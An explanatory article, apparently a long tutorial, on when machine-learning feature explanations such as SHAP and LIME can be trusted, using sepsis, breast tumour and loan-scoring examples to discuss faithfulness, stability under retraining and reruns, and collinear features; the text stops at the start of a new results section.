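# When to trust a machine-learning model's feature explanations in medicine and other high-stakes uses

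## What a feature explanation says, and what makes one reliable

Hospitals and banks use machine-learning models to estimate risks, such as the chance that a patient will die in intensive care or that a borrower will default. These models turn inputs called *features*, such as age, lactate level or income, into a number. Many models now come with a *feature explanation* (also called an *attribution*), a set of scores for how much each feature contributed to the output. The usual way to compute these scores in medicine is SHAP, a family of methods that dates from 2017.

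A doctor in an intensive care unit might be treating a patient with sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. A screen shows a model's estimate that the patient has a 30% risk of dying, with a feature explanation beside it: lactate, +12 points; blood pressure, +8 points. Lactate tends to build up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen, so the list looks medically sensible. But whether she should believe it depends on what she takes it to mean.

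*Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology* describes a similar display for the operating room, Prescience, which predicts low blood oxygen during anaesthesia and shows the factors behind the risk. Explanations are close to standard in sepsis research. Mazza, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, reviewed 75 studies of models for intensive-care patients and found explanations in 64, most often from SHAP. Age, lactate and measures of organ failure were among the features that usually ranked highest. But most of these explanations gave a single ranking for the whole group of patients, and few studies linked them to a treatment decision.

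That ranking for the group is a *global* explanation because it averages over many predictions, while the doctor's list is *local* because it concerns one patient. To combine local explanations into a global one, analysts usually drop the plus and minus signs before averaging, so that a feature that raises one patient's risk by 12 points and lowers another's by 12 counts as 12 rather than zero. The two kinds can differ a lot. For example, pregnancy may have a very large effect on the predictions for a few patients but hardly show in the average.

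For a model that analyses images, the features are pixels or patches, and the explanation is a *heat map*, which uses colour to mark the regions that mattered. Grad-CAM heat maps were among the most common explanations in *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, although only 40 of its 213 studies offered any explanation. For tables of measurements, the explanation is typically a chart with the most important feature at the top. *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* found that these charts most often show 20 features, and that 21 of the 22 studies with explanations used SHAP.

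### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. In SHAP, the features are the team members, and the winnings are the difference between the patient's predicted risk and a baseline.

Suppose the model for the doctor's patient has only two features, lactate and blood pressure. With neither known, its average prediction is 10%. This rises to 18% with only her lactate known, 14% with only her blood pressure, and 30% with both. Lactate's credit depends on whether it is added first or second, so the rule averages its contribution over both orders.

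| Order | Lactate adds | Blood pressure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 18 − 10 = 8 | 30 − 18 = 12 |
| Blood pressure first | 30 − 14 = 16 | 14 − 10 = 4 |
| Average | 12 | 8 |

The averages are the *Shapley values*, and they sum to 20, exactly the rise from 10% to 30%. For *d* features the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

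Here *N* is the set of all features, *S* is any group of features that leaves out feature *i*, and *v(S)* is the prediction when only the features in *S* are known. The bracket is the change in the prediction when feature *i* is added to *S*. The fraction is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features, each fraction is one half, so lactate's value is ½ × 8 + ½ × 16 = 12.

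Without the lactate result, the risk would have been 14%, not the 18% a doctor might get by subtracting lactate's 12 points from 30. Lactate alone adds 8 points and blood pressure alone adds 4. The other 8 of the 20 points arise only when the two occur together, and the rule splits those evenly. That's a reasonable convention, but nothing inside the model assigns four of the joint points to lactate.

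Lundberg and Lee (2017) argued for this convention in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP. They required three properties of explanations that add up one score per feature. The scores plus the baseline must equal the prediction. A feature missing from the input must score zero. If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, that feature's score must not fall. Only Shapley values satisfy all three. However, the theorem covers only how to divide credit among the features once the four numbers 10, 18, 14 and 30 are given, and getting those numbers involves further choices.

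### Background data and the need to estimate

Most models can't make a prediction if an input such as blood pressure is missing. SHAP fills the gap with values from *background data*, a set of reference cases. To find the prediction for "lactate alone", the software keeps the patient's lactate, takes a blood pressure from each reference case in turn, and averages the model's outputs. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant with a good payment history, low savings and a large loan. To measure what the payment history contributes, SHAP compares predictions that use the applicant's own history with predictions that use other people's.

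So every score is a comparison with somebody. If the reference cases are patients on an ordinary ward, the baseline might be 10%, and the explanation has 20 points to share out. If they are other intensive-care patients, the baseline might be 25%, which leaves 5 points, and a lactate level that stood out on the ward may now look ordinary and drop down the list. Neither list is mistaken. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, make the general point that no method of this type is free of assumptions, and they count dependence on the reference as a fault only when analysts fail to state which one they used or present the result as the only possible one. (When features are correlated, borrowing values can also produce patients who could not exist, and there are rival ways of filling the gaps.)

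Exact SHAP scores are hard to compute for most models with many features, because each added feature doubles the number of combinations. Twenty features make 1,048,576 combinations. With 100 reference cases, a common setting, an exact calculation for one patient would need more than 100 million predictions. General-purpose SHAP software therefore uses a sample of the combinations and a sample of the reference cases. A different sample can give different scores for the same patient and model. For models built from decision trees, a method called TreeSHAP computes exact values in a time that depends on the number and size of the trees instead of doubling with each feature.

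### LIME and permutation importance

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates LIME with a model that predicts flu. LIME makes many copies of a patient's record with pieces of information switched off, runs the model on each copy, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. It then fits a weighted sum of a few features to approximate the model's outputs for records similar to the patient's. The weights in this sum are the explanation. In the flu example, sneezing and headache count towards flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

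LIME's fit holds only near the one case being explained, and the weights it gives features need not add up to the prediction. Lundberg and Lee showed that the difference from SHAP is in how the copies are weighted, and that one particular weighting makes the same kind of fit produce Shapley values. LIME also depends on random draws. Ribeiro and colleagues thought it fairly robust to them, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that the uncertainty from sampling is too large to overlook.

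*Permutation importance* measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature. An analyst shuffles one column of the data, so that each patient gets some other patient's lactate, and checks how much worse the predictions become. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, express the result as a ratio of losses, where the loss is the average penalty for wrong predictions. A value of 2 means that shuffling the feature doubles the loss, and a value of 1 means that the loss stays the same. Unlike SHAP, the method requires the patients' actual outcomes, so the two can disagree. Suppose a model relies heavily on a feature but treats high values as dangerous when they are protective. SHAP gives the feature a large score because it changes the predictions a great deal, but its permutation importance can fall below 1 because shuffling it makes the predictions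 better.

### Four meanings of "reliable"

People who call an explanation reliable may mean that it matches the model, that it stays the same when it should, that it identifies causes in the patient, or that it helps its reader. An explanation can easily have one of these properties without the others.

An explanation is *faithful* if it agrees with what the model computes. One way to test this is to alter the features with the highest scores and see whether the prediction moves as far as the scores imply. Sarpong and Commey distinguish faithfulness from *plausibility*, which is agreement with experts. A heat map may cover exactly the tumour that a radiologist has outlined while the model relies on a scanner label in the corner of the image. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) defines "faithful" more narrowly, calling a ranking faithful to a model if it puts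 one feature above another whenever the first has the higher score for that model. A ranking can meet this definition even where the scores themselves misdescribe the model, because the definition takes the scores as given.

An explanation is *stable* if it stays the same when something that should not matter changes. A claim of stability has to specify what changed. A *rerun* computes the explanation again for the same model. A *retrain* fits a new model by the same procedure, perhaps changing only the random numbers that start the process. An analyst can also alter the data slightly, for instance by leaving out a tenth of the patients. Stability is easy to fake. A program that prints "age, lactate, blood pressure" for every patient, whatever the model, is stable but has no connection with the model. A more plausible example is using the same reference patient on every run, which removes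 the variation from drawing reference cases but makes the explanation a comparison with one arbitrary person.

Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, call an explanation "reliable" only if it agrees with the truth. Since the true explanation is hardly ever available for comparison, they measure stability instead. They treat it as a prerequisite because a finding that changes under small disturbances is unlikely to be right. This argument is convincing when the explanation is rerun on the same model, since any change in the list of features comes from the calculation. It is less convincing when the model is retrained, because two models trained on the same records may use the features differently, and faithful explanations of them should then differ.

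Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the reader wants to know. Caraker and colleagues distinguish explaining one specific model from explaining what a whole class of models learns. The doctor who wonders why this software gave her patient 30% needs an explanation of that one model, so it doesn't matter to her what another model would have listed. A researcher who writes that lactate is the strongest predictor of death in sepsis is making a broader claim, which is wrong if lactate ranks first in only half of the retrained models. Caraker and colleagues also argue that local lists are, on average, at least as unstable under retraining as global ones, because averaging over patients cancels some of the noise. This is plausible as a rule of thumb, but inferring more changes in order from more noise assumes that the gap between two features is about as wide for a single patient as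 for the average. For a patient with an extreme lactate level, the gap may be so wide that lactate ranks first every time.

An explanation can describe a model accurately without showing what causes the outcome. Mazza and colleagues list vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, among the features that sepsis models often highlight. Doctors give these drugs to patients whose circulation is failing, and such patients die more often. A high score for vasopressors can be faithful to the model and stable under every kind of change, but a doctor who took it as a reason to stop the drug could kill someone. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a study of live births after fertility treatment, includes the same warning about its own results: a high SHAP score for embryo quality or the woman's age is no evidence that changing it would change the chance of a birth.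 A real cause can also be a false explanation of a model, as when smoking is given as the reason for a lung cancer prediction by a model whose only inputs are age and postcode.

A correct explanation can still be useless. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, nobody can be expected to understand it, even if they can see every weight. A short list can also be useless if it contains only what the doctor already knows, such as that her patient is 88. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found explanations in only 16 of 169 studies, and concluded that using SHAP or LIME did not by itself show that the explanations were meaningful, stable or helpful in decisions.

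An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't identify a cause or rank features consistently. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a data set in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. An ID number doesn't cause disease, but an explanation that listed it first would be very valuable to a developer, because it would reveal that the model had picked up an accident of record-keeping. Similarly, if two versions of a list differ only in whether systolic or mean blood pressure comes first, the ranking is unstable, but the doctor will check the same thing either way.

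### Interchangeable features and how to measure disagreement

That last example involves *collinear* features, which are so strongly correlated that a model can use one in place of another. Suppose a data set records body weight in both kilograms and pounds, so that the correlation between the two is exactly 1 on a scale from −1 to 1. Model A uses only the kilograms and adds 0.5 points of risk for each one. Model B uses only the pounds and adds 0.227 points for each. For a patient 20 kilograms (44 pounds) above average, both add 10 points. If SHAP fills each gap independently of the other features, it credits all 10 points to kilograms in model A and to pounds in model B. Each explanation is faithful to its model, but no amount of patient data could show which model is better, because both give every patient the same score.

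Real measurements are seldom tied that tightly, but the same thing happens in milder form. Many models can predict about equally well but use the features differently, which is called the *Rashomon effect*. Fisher and colleagues trace the term to Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses give different accounts of one encounter. They define a *Rashomon set* as all the models of a given type whose loss is at most a chosen amount above that of a reference model. If the reference model is wrong about 10% of patients and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set includes every model of that type that is wrong about 11% or fewer. One of them may depend on lactate and another on kidney function. Fisher and colleagues propose reporting a feature's lowest and highest importance across the set. A range from 1.0 to 1.8 for lactate would mean that at least one good model doesn't rely on it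 and some rely on it heavily.

The *flip rate* measures how often two features swap rank between training runs, and researchers compute it in two ways. Suppose an analyst trains 20 models, and lactate ranks above age in 14 of them and below it in 6. The first version is the share of runs in the minority order, which is 6 out of 20, or 30%. The second is the share of pairs of runs that disagree, which is 84 (14 × 6) out of 190, or 44%. Caraker and colleagues use both versions. Because the same models give two different values, a flip rate means little unless the author specifies the version. In either version, a value near 50% means that the order of the two features is close to random.

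For a high flip rate, two features must be nearly equal in importance as well as correlated. Caraker and colleagues give a formula for this based on the normal distribution. If the average gap between the two scores is as large as the gap's standard deviation across retrained models, about 16% of the models reverse the order. If it is twice as large, about 2% do. Printed lists are usually *total rankings*, which put every pair of features in order and allow no ties, so they don't show whether one feature leads the next by a little or a lot.

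*Rank correlation* compares two whole lists. The common version, Spearman's, takes the difference *D* between each feature's positions in the two lists and computes

$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum D^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

for *n* features. Identical lists score 1, and a list compared with its own reverse scores −1. If five features keep their places except that the first and second swap, the squared differences sum to 2, and *r* is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Swapping the fourth and fifth gives 0.9 as well, though a doctor who reads only the top line would notice the first change and miss the second. With 30 features, a swap at the very top leaves the rank correlation above 0.999. An author can therefore report almost perfect agreement between two lists that give the patient different main reasons, which is why some studies prefer measures that look only at the top few features or weight them more heavily.

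## Breast tumour measurements that change rank when the model is retrained

Researchers who test explanation methods often use the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which describe 569 samples of cells that doctors drew from breast lumps with a fine needle. The task is to tell malignant lumps from benign ones. Software outlined the cell nuclei in an image of each sample and measured ten properties, such as radius, perimeter, area and concave points (dents in the outline). The data give each property's mean over the nuclei, its standard error, and its "worst" value, the mean of the three largest readings. That makes 30 features, several of which are nearly the same measurement.

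Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models on these data with XGBoost, a popular program for *gradient boosting*. This technique builds a model out of small decision trees, one after another, and fits each new tree to the errors that the earlier trees left. The settings stayed the same throughout, but each run had its own random seed (the number that starts the program's random choices) and its own division of the samples into training and test sets. They then ranked the features of each model by the average size of their SHAP scores. Some pairs came out in nearly random order:

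| Pair of features | Correlation | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Worst perimeter and worst area | 0.98 | 48% |
| Mean concavity and mean concave points | 0.96 | 42% |
| Worst radius and worst perimeter | 0.99 | 36% |
| Mean radius and mean perimeter | 0.99 | 28% |
| Mean area and mean concave points | 0.82 | 2% |

These rates must be the share of runs that put the two features in the less common order. The other version of the flip rate, the share of pairs of runs that disagree, cannot be 2%, because a single reversal among 50 models makes 4% of the pairs disagree. Worst perimeter and worst area were therefore in one order in 24 models and in the opposite order in 26, while mean area and mean concave points swapped in only one model.

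With XGBoost, 162 of the 435 pairs of features (37%) had a flip rate above 10%. Two other boosting programs, LightGBM and CatBoost, gave 183 and 160 such pairs, so the problem isn't specific to XGBoost. Small neural networks did worse, with 380 pairs (87%), and noise from SHAP's own sampling accounts for only a minor part of that.

### What has to change before features swap

Dividing the samples anew changes both which patients the model learns from and which patients the explanation averages over. As a control, Caraker and colleagues set aside one fixed fifth of the samples for testing and trained all 50 models on the rest. The only remaining randomness came from XGBoost, which drew a new random 80% of the rows for each tree. The number of pairs with a flip rate above 10% fell from 162 (37%) to 102 (23%).

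They conclude that about 63% of the original instability came from the models and the rest from the changing test sets. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because fixing the split also gave every model the same training samples. Some of the 60 pairs that became stable may have been swapping rank because the models had been trained on different patients. Two hospitals that each train a model on their own records would face that kind of variation.

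Without random sampling of rows and columns, all 50 models were identical whatever the seed, and no features swapped ranks. So retraining changes an explanation only if something differs between the runs, such as the sampled rows, the settings or the data.

Deterministic training doesn't help much, though. In a further test, they trained deterministic models on 50 different subsets, each containing 80% of the rows, and found 45 unstable pairs, whose order depended on which patients were included. The matching run, with random row sampling on unchanged data, had 67. They describe the instability from changing the data as comparable or greater, but by this count it is smaller. The 67 is also well below the 102 from the fixed-test-set control, which had the same kind of randomness, so these counts seem to depend a good deal on the settings. A hospital that fixes the seed will get the same list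 every time, but the order of perimeter and area in that list still depends on which patients are in the sample.

### Why high correlation is not enough

Perimeter and area are nearly interchangeable to a decision tree because cell nuclei are close to round. A tree only tests whether a value is above some threshold, and if nuclei were perfectly round, "perimeter above 100" and "area above 796" would pick out the same samples. Credit in the models can therefore shift between the two features almost freely.

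Whether the two features swap rank depends on how far apart their scores are on average. Over the 50 models, worst perimeter had an average score of 0.940 and worst area 0.901. The standard deviation of the gap between them was nearly seven times the average gap. For that ratio, the formula based on the normal distribution gives a predicted flip rate of 44%, close to the observed 48%.

Correlation between two features makes the gap between them vary more. In an ordinary linear regression, the variance of the difference between their weights is proportional to 1/(1 − *r*), where *r* is their correlation. This factor is 50 at a correlation of 0.98 and 5.6 at 0.82, so the typical variation is three times as large for the more tightly correlated pair. But even wide variation seldom reverses a big lead. Mean area and mean concave points are correlated because malignant nuclei tend to be both large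 and dented, but they carry different information, and the models relied more on the same one in 49 of 50 runs. The radius and perimeter pairs also show that correlation alone doesn't determine how often a pair changes rank, since they have the highest correlation in the table but not the highest flip rates.

Correlated features do not always swap rank when a model is retrained. Caraker and colleagues examined 32,581 loans from the lender Lending Club and found three pairs of features with correlations of at least about 0.5, none of which was unstable. The most closely correlated pair was the borrower's age and the length of their credit history, at 0.86. Age contributed about three times as much as credit history, and ordinary variation between models was too small to close that gap.

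The paper also reports simulations that controlled the correlation and the true effects of two features. With exactly equal effects, the flip rate was about 50% even at a correlation of 0.5. With effects that differed by 0.2 (roughly 1.1 against 0.9), it was zero at a correlation of 0.5 and 48% at 0.9. High correlation therefore raises the difference in importance needed to keep two features in order. The size of that difference is uncertain, because a second set of simulations in the paper has a flip rate of zero at a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2, where the first has 48%. The paper's summary that ranking a collinear pair "reduces to a coin flip" holds for pairs of equal importance but is too strong as a general claim.

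### A fixed order cannot match two opposite orders

The paper's title result is a theorem that if retraining can reverse which of two features scores higher, no ranking of features can be faithful to every model, the same for every model, and total. Faithful here means that the ranking always puts the feature with the higher score first, and total means that it has no ties.

In the proof, model P gives worst perimeter a higher score than worst area, and model A does the reverse. A total ranking allows no ties, so it must place one of these features above the other, and it must use the same order for every model. If it places perimeter higher, it is unfaithful to model A. If it places area higher, it is unfaithful to model P.

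Caraker and colleagues also verified the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof is sound, but the theorem nearly restates its assumption, because a ranking that isn't allowed to depend on the model obviously can't agree with models that disagree with each other. They acknowledge this in an appendix, where they compare it with Arrow's theorem, a 1951 result about the limits of combining voters' preferences into one ranking. They write that Arrow's theorem is much deeper because it allows the outcome to depend on all the voters, and a conflict still arises.

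The theorem also applies however rarely a pair changes order. One model that reverses the pair is enough, so the theorem covers mean area and mean concave points as well as worst perimeter and worst area. The measured flip rates are needed to distinguish a fixed order that is wrong for one model in 50, which would bother few people, from one that is wrong for 24 in 50, which is worthless. The paper proves a more informative result for two features that are exactly interchangeable, both in the data and in how the program treats them. Each order then has a probability of one half, so any fixed order is wrong for half of the models. Real features are rarely that interchangeable, and worst perimeter has a slight edge over worst area.

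The theorem doesn't limit someone who only wants to explain the one model in use, like the doctor with her patient, and is willing to give up stability. A ranking by that model's own scores is faithful to it and can be total. Caraker and colleagues accept this and don't regard their result as a criticism of SHAP. They also note that a fixed program with a fixed seed gives a reproducible ranking.

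They reply that many people who publish rankings are making claims about more than one model. They report that published studies have presented the order of the four most unstable pairs in the table above as settled. If a paper names worst perimeter as the key predictor of malignancy, another team that repeats the analysis has about an even chance of finding worst area ahead. The same is true for a hospital that retrains its model every year and compares the explanations, or for an auditor who trains a copy. An analyst who wanted perimeter on top could also try a few seeds until it ranked first.

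This reply seems right, but it covers less than the word "impossibility" suggests. The order of perimeter and area fails to replicate, but the finding that large nuclei point to cancer survives, because it doesn't depend on which of the two measurements is ranked higher. A researcher can give up the complete ranking and report the two as tied, for instance after averaging over many retrained models. Little is lost, except for someone who has to choose which of the two to measure or wants to know which one a particular model uses.

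### How boosting favours the feature it splits on first

The theorem assumes that models disagree. For boosted trees, Caraker and colleagues also propose a mechanism that would make the disagreement large. Suppose worst perimeter and worst area separate the samples equally well. The first tree has to split on one of them, and tiny differences, such as which rows the program happened to draw, decide which. The program then fits the next tree to the errors that remain. If the first tree split on area, much of the signal that the two features share is already gone from those errors, so perimeter can add little beyond the small part of its signal that area lacks. The researchers argue that area keeps a slight advantage because the first tree fitted it only partly. The next tree is then a little more likely to split on area again, and this advantage adds up over hundreds of trees. With another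 seed, the first tree might split on perimeter, and perimeter might end up with most of the credit, although the two models make almost the same predictions.

To estimate the size of the effect, they treat each tree as a contest that a feature wins in proportion to the signal it has to offer. Let both features have a variance of 1 and a correlation of *r*. Once area is known, the variance left in perimeter is 1 − *r*². Area counts with its full variance of 1. The total on offer is 2 − *r*², so area wins a share of 1/(2 − *r*²) of the trees and perimeter wins (1 − *r*²)/(2 − *r*²). Dividing one by the other gives

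$$\frac{\text{splits on area}}{\text{splits on perimeter}} = \frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

At a correlation of 0.9, *r*² is 0.81 and the ratio is 1/0.19, or 5.26. Out of 100 trees, 84 would split on area and 16 on perimeter. If SHAP scores are proportional to the number of splits, area's score would also be 5.26 times perimeter's.

Caraker and colleagues compared this with the ratios they measured in XGBoost models trained on synthetic data, where the features came in groups of five with a known correlation. The depth of a tree is the number of tests it applies in a row.

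| Correlation | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted ratio | 1.10 | 1.33 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| Trees with one split | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Depth 6 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| Depth 10 | 2.23 | 2.25 | 2.28 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

The prediction is far too high where correlation is strong. Replacing *r*² with 0.64*r*² corrects this for trees with one split, because a single yes-or-no question captures only about 64% of the variance of a normally distributed feature. The prediction at a correlation of 0.9 then falls to about 2.06, close to the measured 1.99. The correction doesn't work for deeper trees. At depth 6, the depth of the breast cancer models, the ratio is already 1.65 at a correlation of 0.3 and rises to just 1.90 at 0.9, so most of that imbalance has little to do with correlation.

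The poor fit may come partly from the derivation. It assumes that perimeter loses the signal it shares with area, but that area keeps its full signal in every round, even though earlier trees have already fitted part of it. It also assumes that each tree corrects only a small part of the remaining error, whereas in this test each tree applied its whole correction. The paper's computer-checked proof of the ratio doesn't test these assumptions, because it takes the split counts as an axiom and confirms only the algebra that follows. Caraker and colleagues call the formula an order-of-magnitude prediction.

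In a companion paper, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) look at the mechanism more closely. In their two-step example, the outcome depends only on feature A, and feature B is merely correlated with A, with correlation *r*. After boosting has used A once, A still offers 1/*r*² times as much improvement as B. That ratio was the same before the first step, so the example shows only that boosting prefers the feature that drives the outcome. They concede that when the outcome depends equally on both features, simple linear boosting alternates between them, because fitting A uses up more of A's signal than of B's and leaves B ahead in the next round. Any lasting advantage for the first feature must then come from something specific to trees, such as their thresholds, their depth, or the practice of hiding a random subset of the features from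 each tree.

### One large model, random forests and Lasso

The companion paper's experiments are better evidence than the algebra. If a feature's early chance advantage grows with every tree, a longer sequence of trees should concentrate more credit on one feature. Caraker and colleagues tested this on a group of five equally important features with a correlation of 0.9. As they added trees to a single model, the top feature's share of the group's credit rose steadily. The share stayed flat when they divided the same total number of trees among independently trained models and averaged the explanations.

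They also trained one very large model, with about 15,000 trees built in sequence, and compared it with the best of 30 tuned models and with the averaged explanations of 30 models trained with different seeds. The data were synthetic, with 50 features in ten groups of five. They measured stability as the average rank correlation between the importance lists from 50 repetitions, each with newly drawn data.

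| Correlation within groups | One large model | Best of 30 models | Average over 30 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.955 | 0.972 | 0.975 |
| 0.5 | 0.967 | 0.974 | 0.979 |
| 0.7 | 0.958 | 0.967 | 0.978 |
| 0.9 | 0.938 | 0.958 | 0.978 |
| 0.95 | 0.927 | 0.952 | 0.980 |

The large model was the least stable at every level of correlation, and Caraker and colleagues regard this as strong evidence for their mechanism. But that includes zero correlation, where no feature has a substitute and an early choice between substitutes can't arise, so something else must be wrong with the model. It also predicted worse, with a typical error of 0.772 at zero correlation against 0.581 for the models with different seeds, when the noise in the data alone accounts for 0.5. An average over 30 explanations will also be steadier than a single one for almost any kind of noise, so it is fairer to compare the large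 model with the best of 30, which is also a single model. The large model falls short of it by 0.017 at zero correlation and 0.025 at 0.95, so correlation adds little.

The evidence is stronger in a real data set on superconductors, with 81 features of 21,263 materials. The large model's stability was 0.721, compared with 0.840 for the best of 30 models, although their prediction errors differed by less than 2%. It seems safe to say that making a boosted model bigger won't make its explanation more stable, and may well make it less stable.

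Random forests are a useful contrast, because they also consist of decision trees but train each tree separately on its own random draw of the data. No tree reacts to the errors of an earlier one, so an early accident has no way to grow. In theory, two equally useful features should get nearly equal numbers of splits once there are enough trees, and the ratio should approach 1. On the breast cancer data, the importance lists of repeated random forests had an average rank correlation of 0.922. For the best of 30 boosted models it was only 0.376, even though every repetition used the same split of the data. (The winning model's settings could differ between repetitions as well as its seed, which probably explains part of that very low figure.)

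Features with nearly equal scores still can't be ranked reliably. When a random forest gives perimeter and area almost the same score, the sizes of those scores are more informative than in a boosted model that gives nearly all the importance to one of them, but a small disturbance can still swap their ranks. In the synthetic data at a correlation of 0.9, random forests matched the averaged boosted models on whole-list stability, at 0.978, but their agreement on the top five features was only 0.375.

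Lasso, a form of linear regression with a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero, is at the other extreme. Caraker and colleagues argue that it keeps one feature from each correlated group and drops the others, so the ratio is infinite at any correlation above zero. This is often roughly true when the correlation is very high and the data are limited, but it can't be true in general. With ample data, the best solution gives equal weights to two equally useful features whose correlation is below 1, because the penalty treats both alike. The paper has no experiments on this point.

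### How common the swaps are

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public data sets, mostly from a collection for comparing machine-learning methods, to see how far the problem extends beyond tumour data. For each one, they trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds and looked at every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. They counted a data set as unstable if any such pair had a flip rate above 10%, meaning that at least 3 of the 20 models ranked the two features in the opposite order from the majority. By this criterion, 52 of the 77 data sets (68%) were unstable.

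A data set counts as unstable if any pair of its features swaps rank, which is easy to meet when there are many features. A data set with 10 features has 45 pairs, and one with 100 has 4,950. Instability was more common in the wider data sets, affecting 40 of the 43 with 20 or more features, compared with 12 of the 34 with fewer. The pair that swaps may also be at the bottom of the ranking, where few people would look. The paper opens by stating that the "most important feature" changes in 68% of the data sets, but the survey didn't measure how often the top feature changed.

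Caraker and colleagues call the 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models are often too few to detect a swap. They give the chance of detection at a 10% threshold as 32% in some places and about 60% in others. A table in an appendix shows that the 32% applies to a pair whose true flip rate is 10%, and the 60% to a pair whose true rate is 15%.

But both figures are for a single pair, while the survey counted a whole data set as unstable if at least one pair crossed the 10% line. In the same table, a pair with a true flip rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing that line by luck. With 20 such pairs, if they were independent, the chance that at least one crosses it would be 79%, even though no pair's true rate exceeds 10%. So the 68% could be too high as well as too low. It supports the claim that at least some correlated features often swap order in data of this kind, especially with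 20 features or more, but it doesn't give the share of published top features that would change.

Nine of the paper's data sets are labelled "healthcare-related", and six of those were unstable. Seven of the nine concern patients: breast cancer, heart disease, liver disease, Parkinson's disease, hepatitis, and two on diabetes. The other two are about whether chemicals break down in the environment and about predicting software defects, so between four and six of the seven patient data sets were unstable. Real clinical data might be worse in one respect, because the outcome to be predicted is often rare. In a simulation with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, 7 of 20 correlated pairs were unstable, and with one positive case for every five negative ones, all 20 were.

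## A loan model that gives different reasons when SHAP is run again

The tumour rankings changed because the models changed, but a list of reasons can also change when the model stays the same. Hwang and colleagues show this with German Credit, a public data set of about 1,000 loan applicants with 16 features each. For applicant number 187, a neural network estimated a 94% chance of being a bad credit risk, which would normally mean a refusal. The researchers ran SHAP five times on that network and applicant. The estimate stayed at 94%, but two of the runs had none of their top three reasons in common.

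Six features reached the top three in at least one run. Their scores, in percentage points, were:

| Feature | Median score | Lowest and highest score | Best and worst rank | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 5.5 | 2.8 to 6.5 | 1 to 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account | 5.0 | 2.5 to 6.5 | 1 to 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan amount | 4.2 | 1.8 to 8.8 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 3.8 | 0.5 to 4.7 | 3 to 11 | 3 of 5 |
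| Loan duration | 2.0 | 1.5 to 7.0 | 2 to 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing loans | 0.4 | 0.4 to 8.4 | 2 to 11 | 1 of 5 |

Savings, the checking account and the loan amount each ranked first in at least one run. The number of existing loans added almost nothing in most runs, but in one it added 8.4 points, more than savings did in any run. An applicant who received only the list from that run might start paying off old loans, even though most of the other lists would have given different reasons.

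### Two kinds of sampling

Each run used a new random sample of 100 of the 790 applicants in the training data as its background data. When a sample happens to include many people with several existing loans, SHAP assigns little importance to the applicant's own loans.

SHAP also samples combinations of features. Sixteen features make 65,536 combinations, and each run tried at most 1,024 of them. The researchers used Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version, which fits a weighted sum to the model's predictions for the combinations it has tried. For a model with *M* features, a combination in which *k* of them are known gets the weight

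$$\pi(k) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}$$

The weighting favours combinations with nearly all features known or nearly all unknown. With 15 features, a combination with one known feature has 1,716 times the weight of a combination with seven.

*Shaping Up SHAP* (Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues, 2023) describes how the software chooses combinations when there are 15 features and a limit of 1,200 combinations. It starts with the 30 combinations that have one feature known or one missing, then adds the 210 that have two known or two missing. It draws the remaining 960 at random, although 960 would cover all 910 combinations at the next level. The random draws come from a pool of 32,526 and include about 3% of it. Each combination in the pool has little weight, but together they hold 49% of the total under the formula. About half of the fit therefore depends on a small sample that differs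 from run to run. In one example from a data set of bean measurements, three runs with identical settings picked different sets of four relevant features for the same bean.

Kelodjou and colleagues propose filling each level before moving to the next. With 1,200 combinations, the software would take all 910 at the third level and draw only the last 50 at random. With 1,150, every run would use the same combinations. They report that this stabilised the explanations without making them less accurate. However, the method doesn't change how reference cases are drawn. It also leaves out the same combinations every time, so rerunning SHAP won't reveal any error this causes.

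Better estimators can also reduce the noise for the same amount of computing. In *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) replace the weighted sum with a more flexible model, such as boosted trees, whose Shapley values are quick to compute. They use sampling to correct that model's errors, and report estimation errors up to 6.5 times lower than Kernel SHAP's.

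### Separate seeds for training and explanation

Many stability studies rerun the whole process, from training to explanation, so their results don't show which step changed the explanations. Hwang and colleagues gave each step its own random seed. They changed only the training seed to measure the effect of retraining, then changed only the explanation seed, using the same trained model, to measure the effect of rerunning SHAP.

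They applied this design to four data sets:

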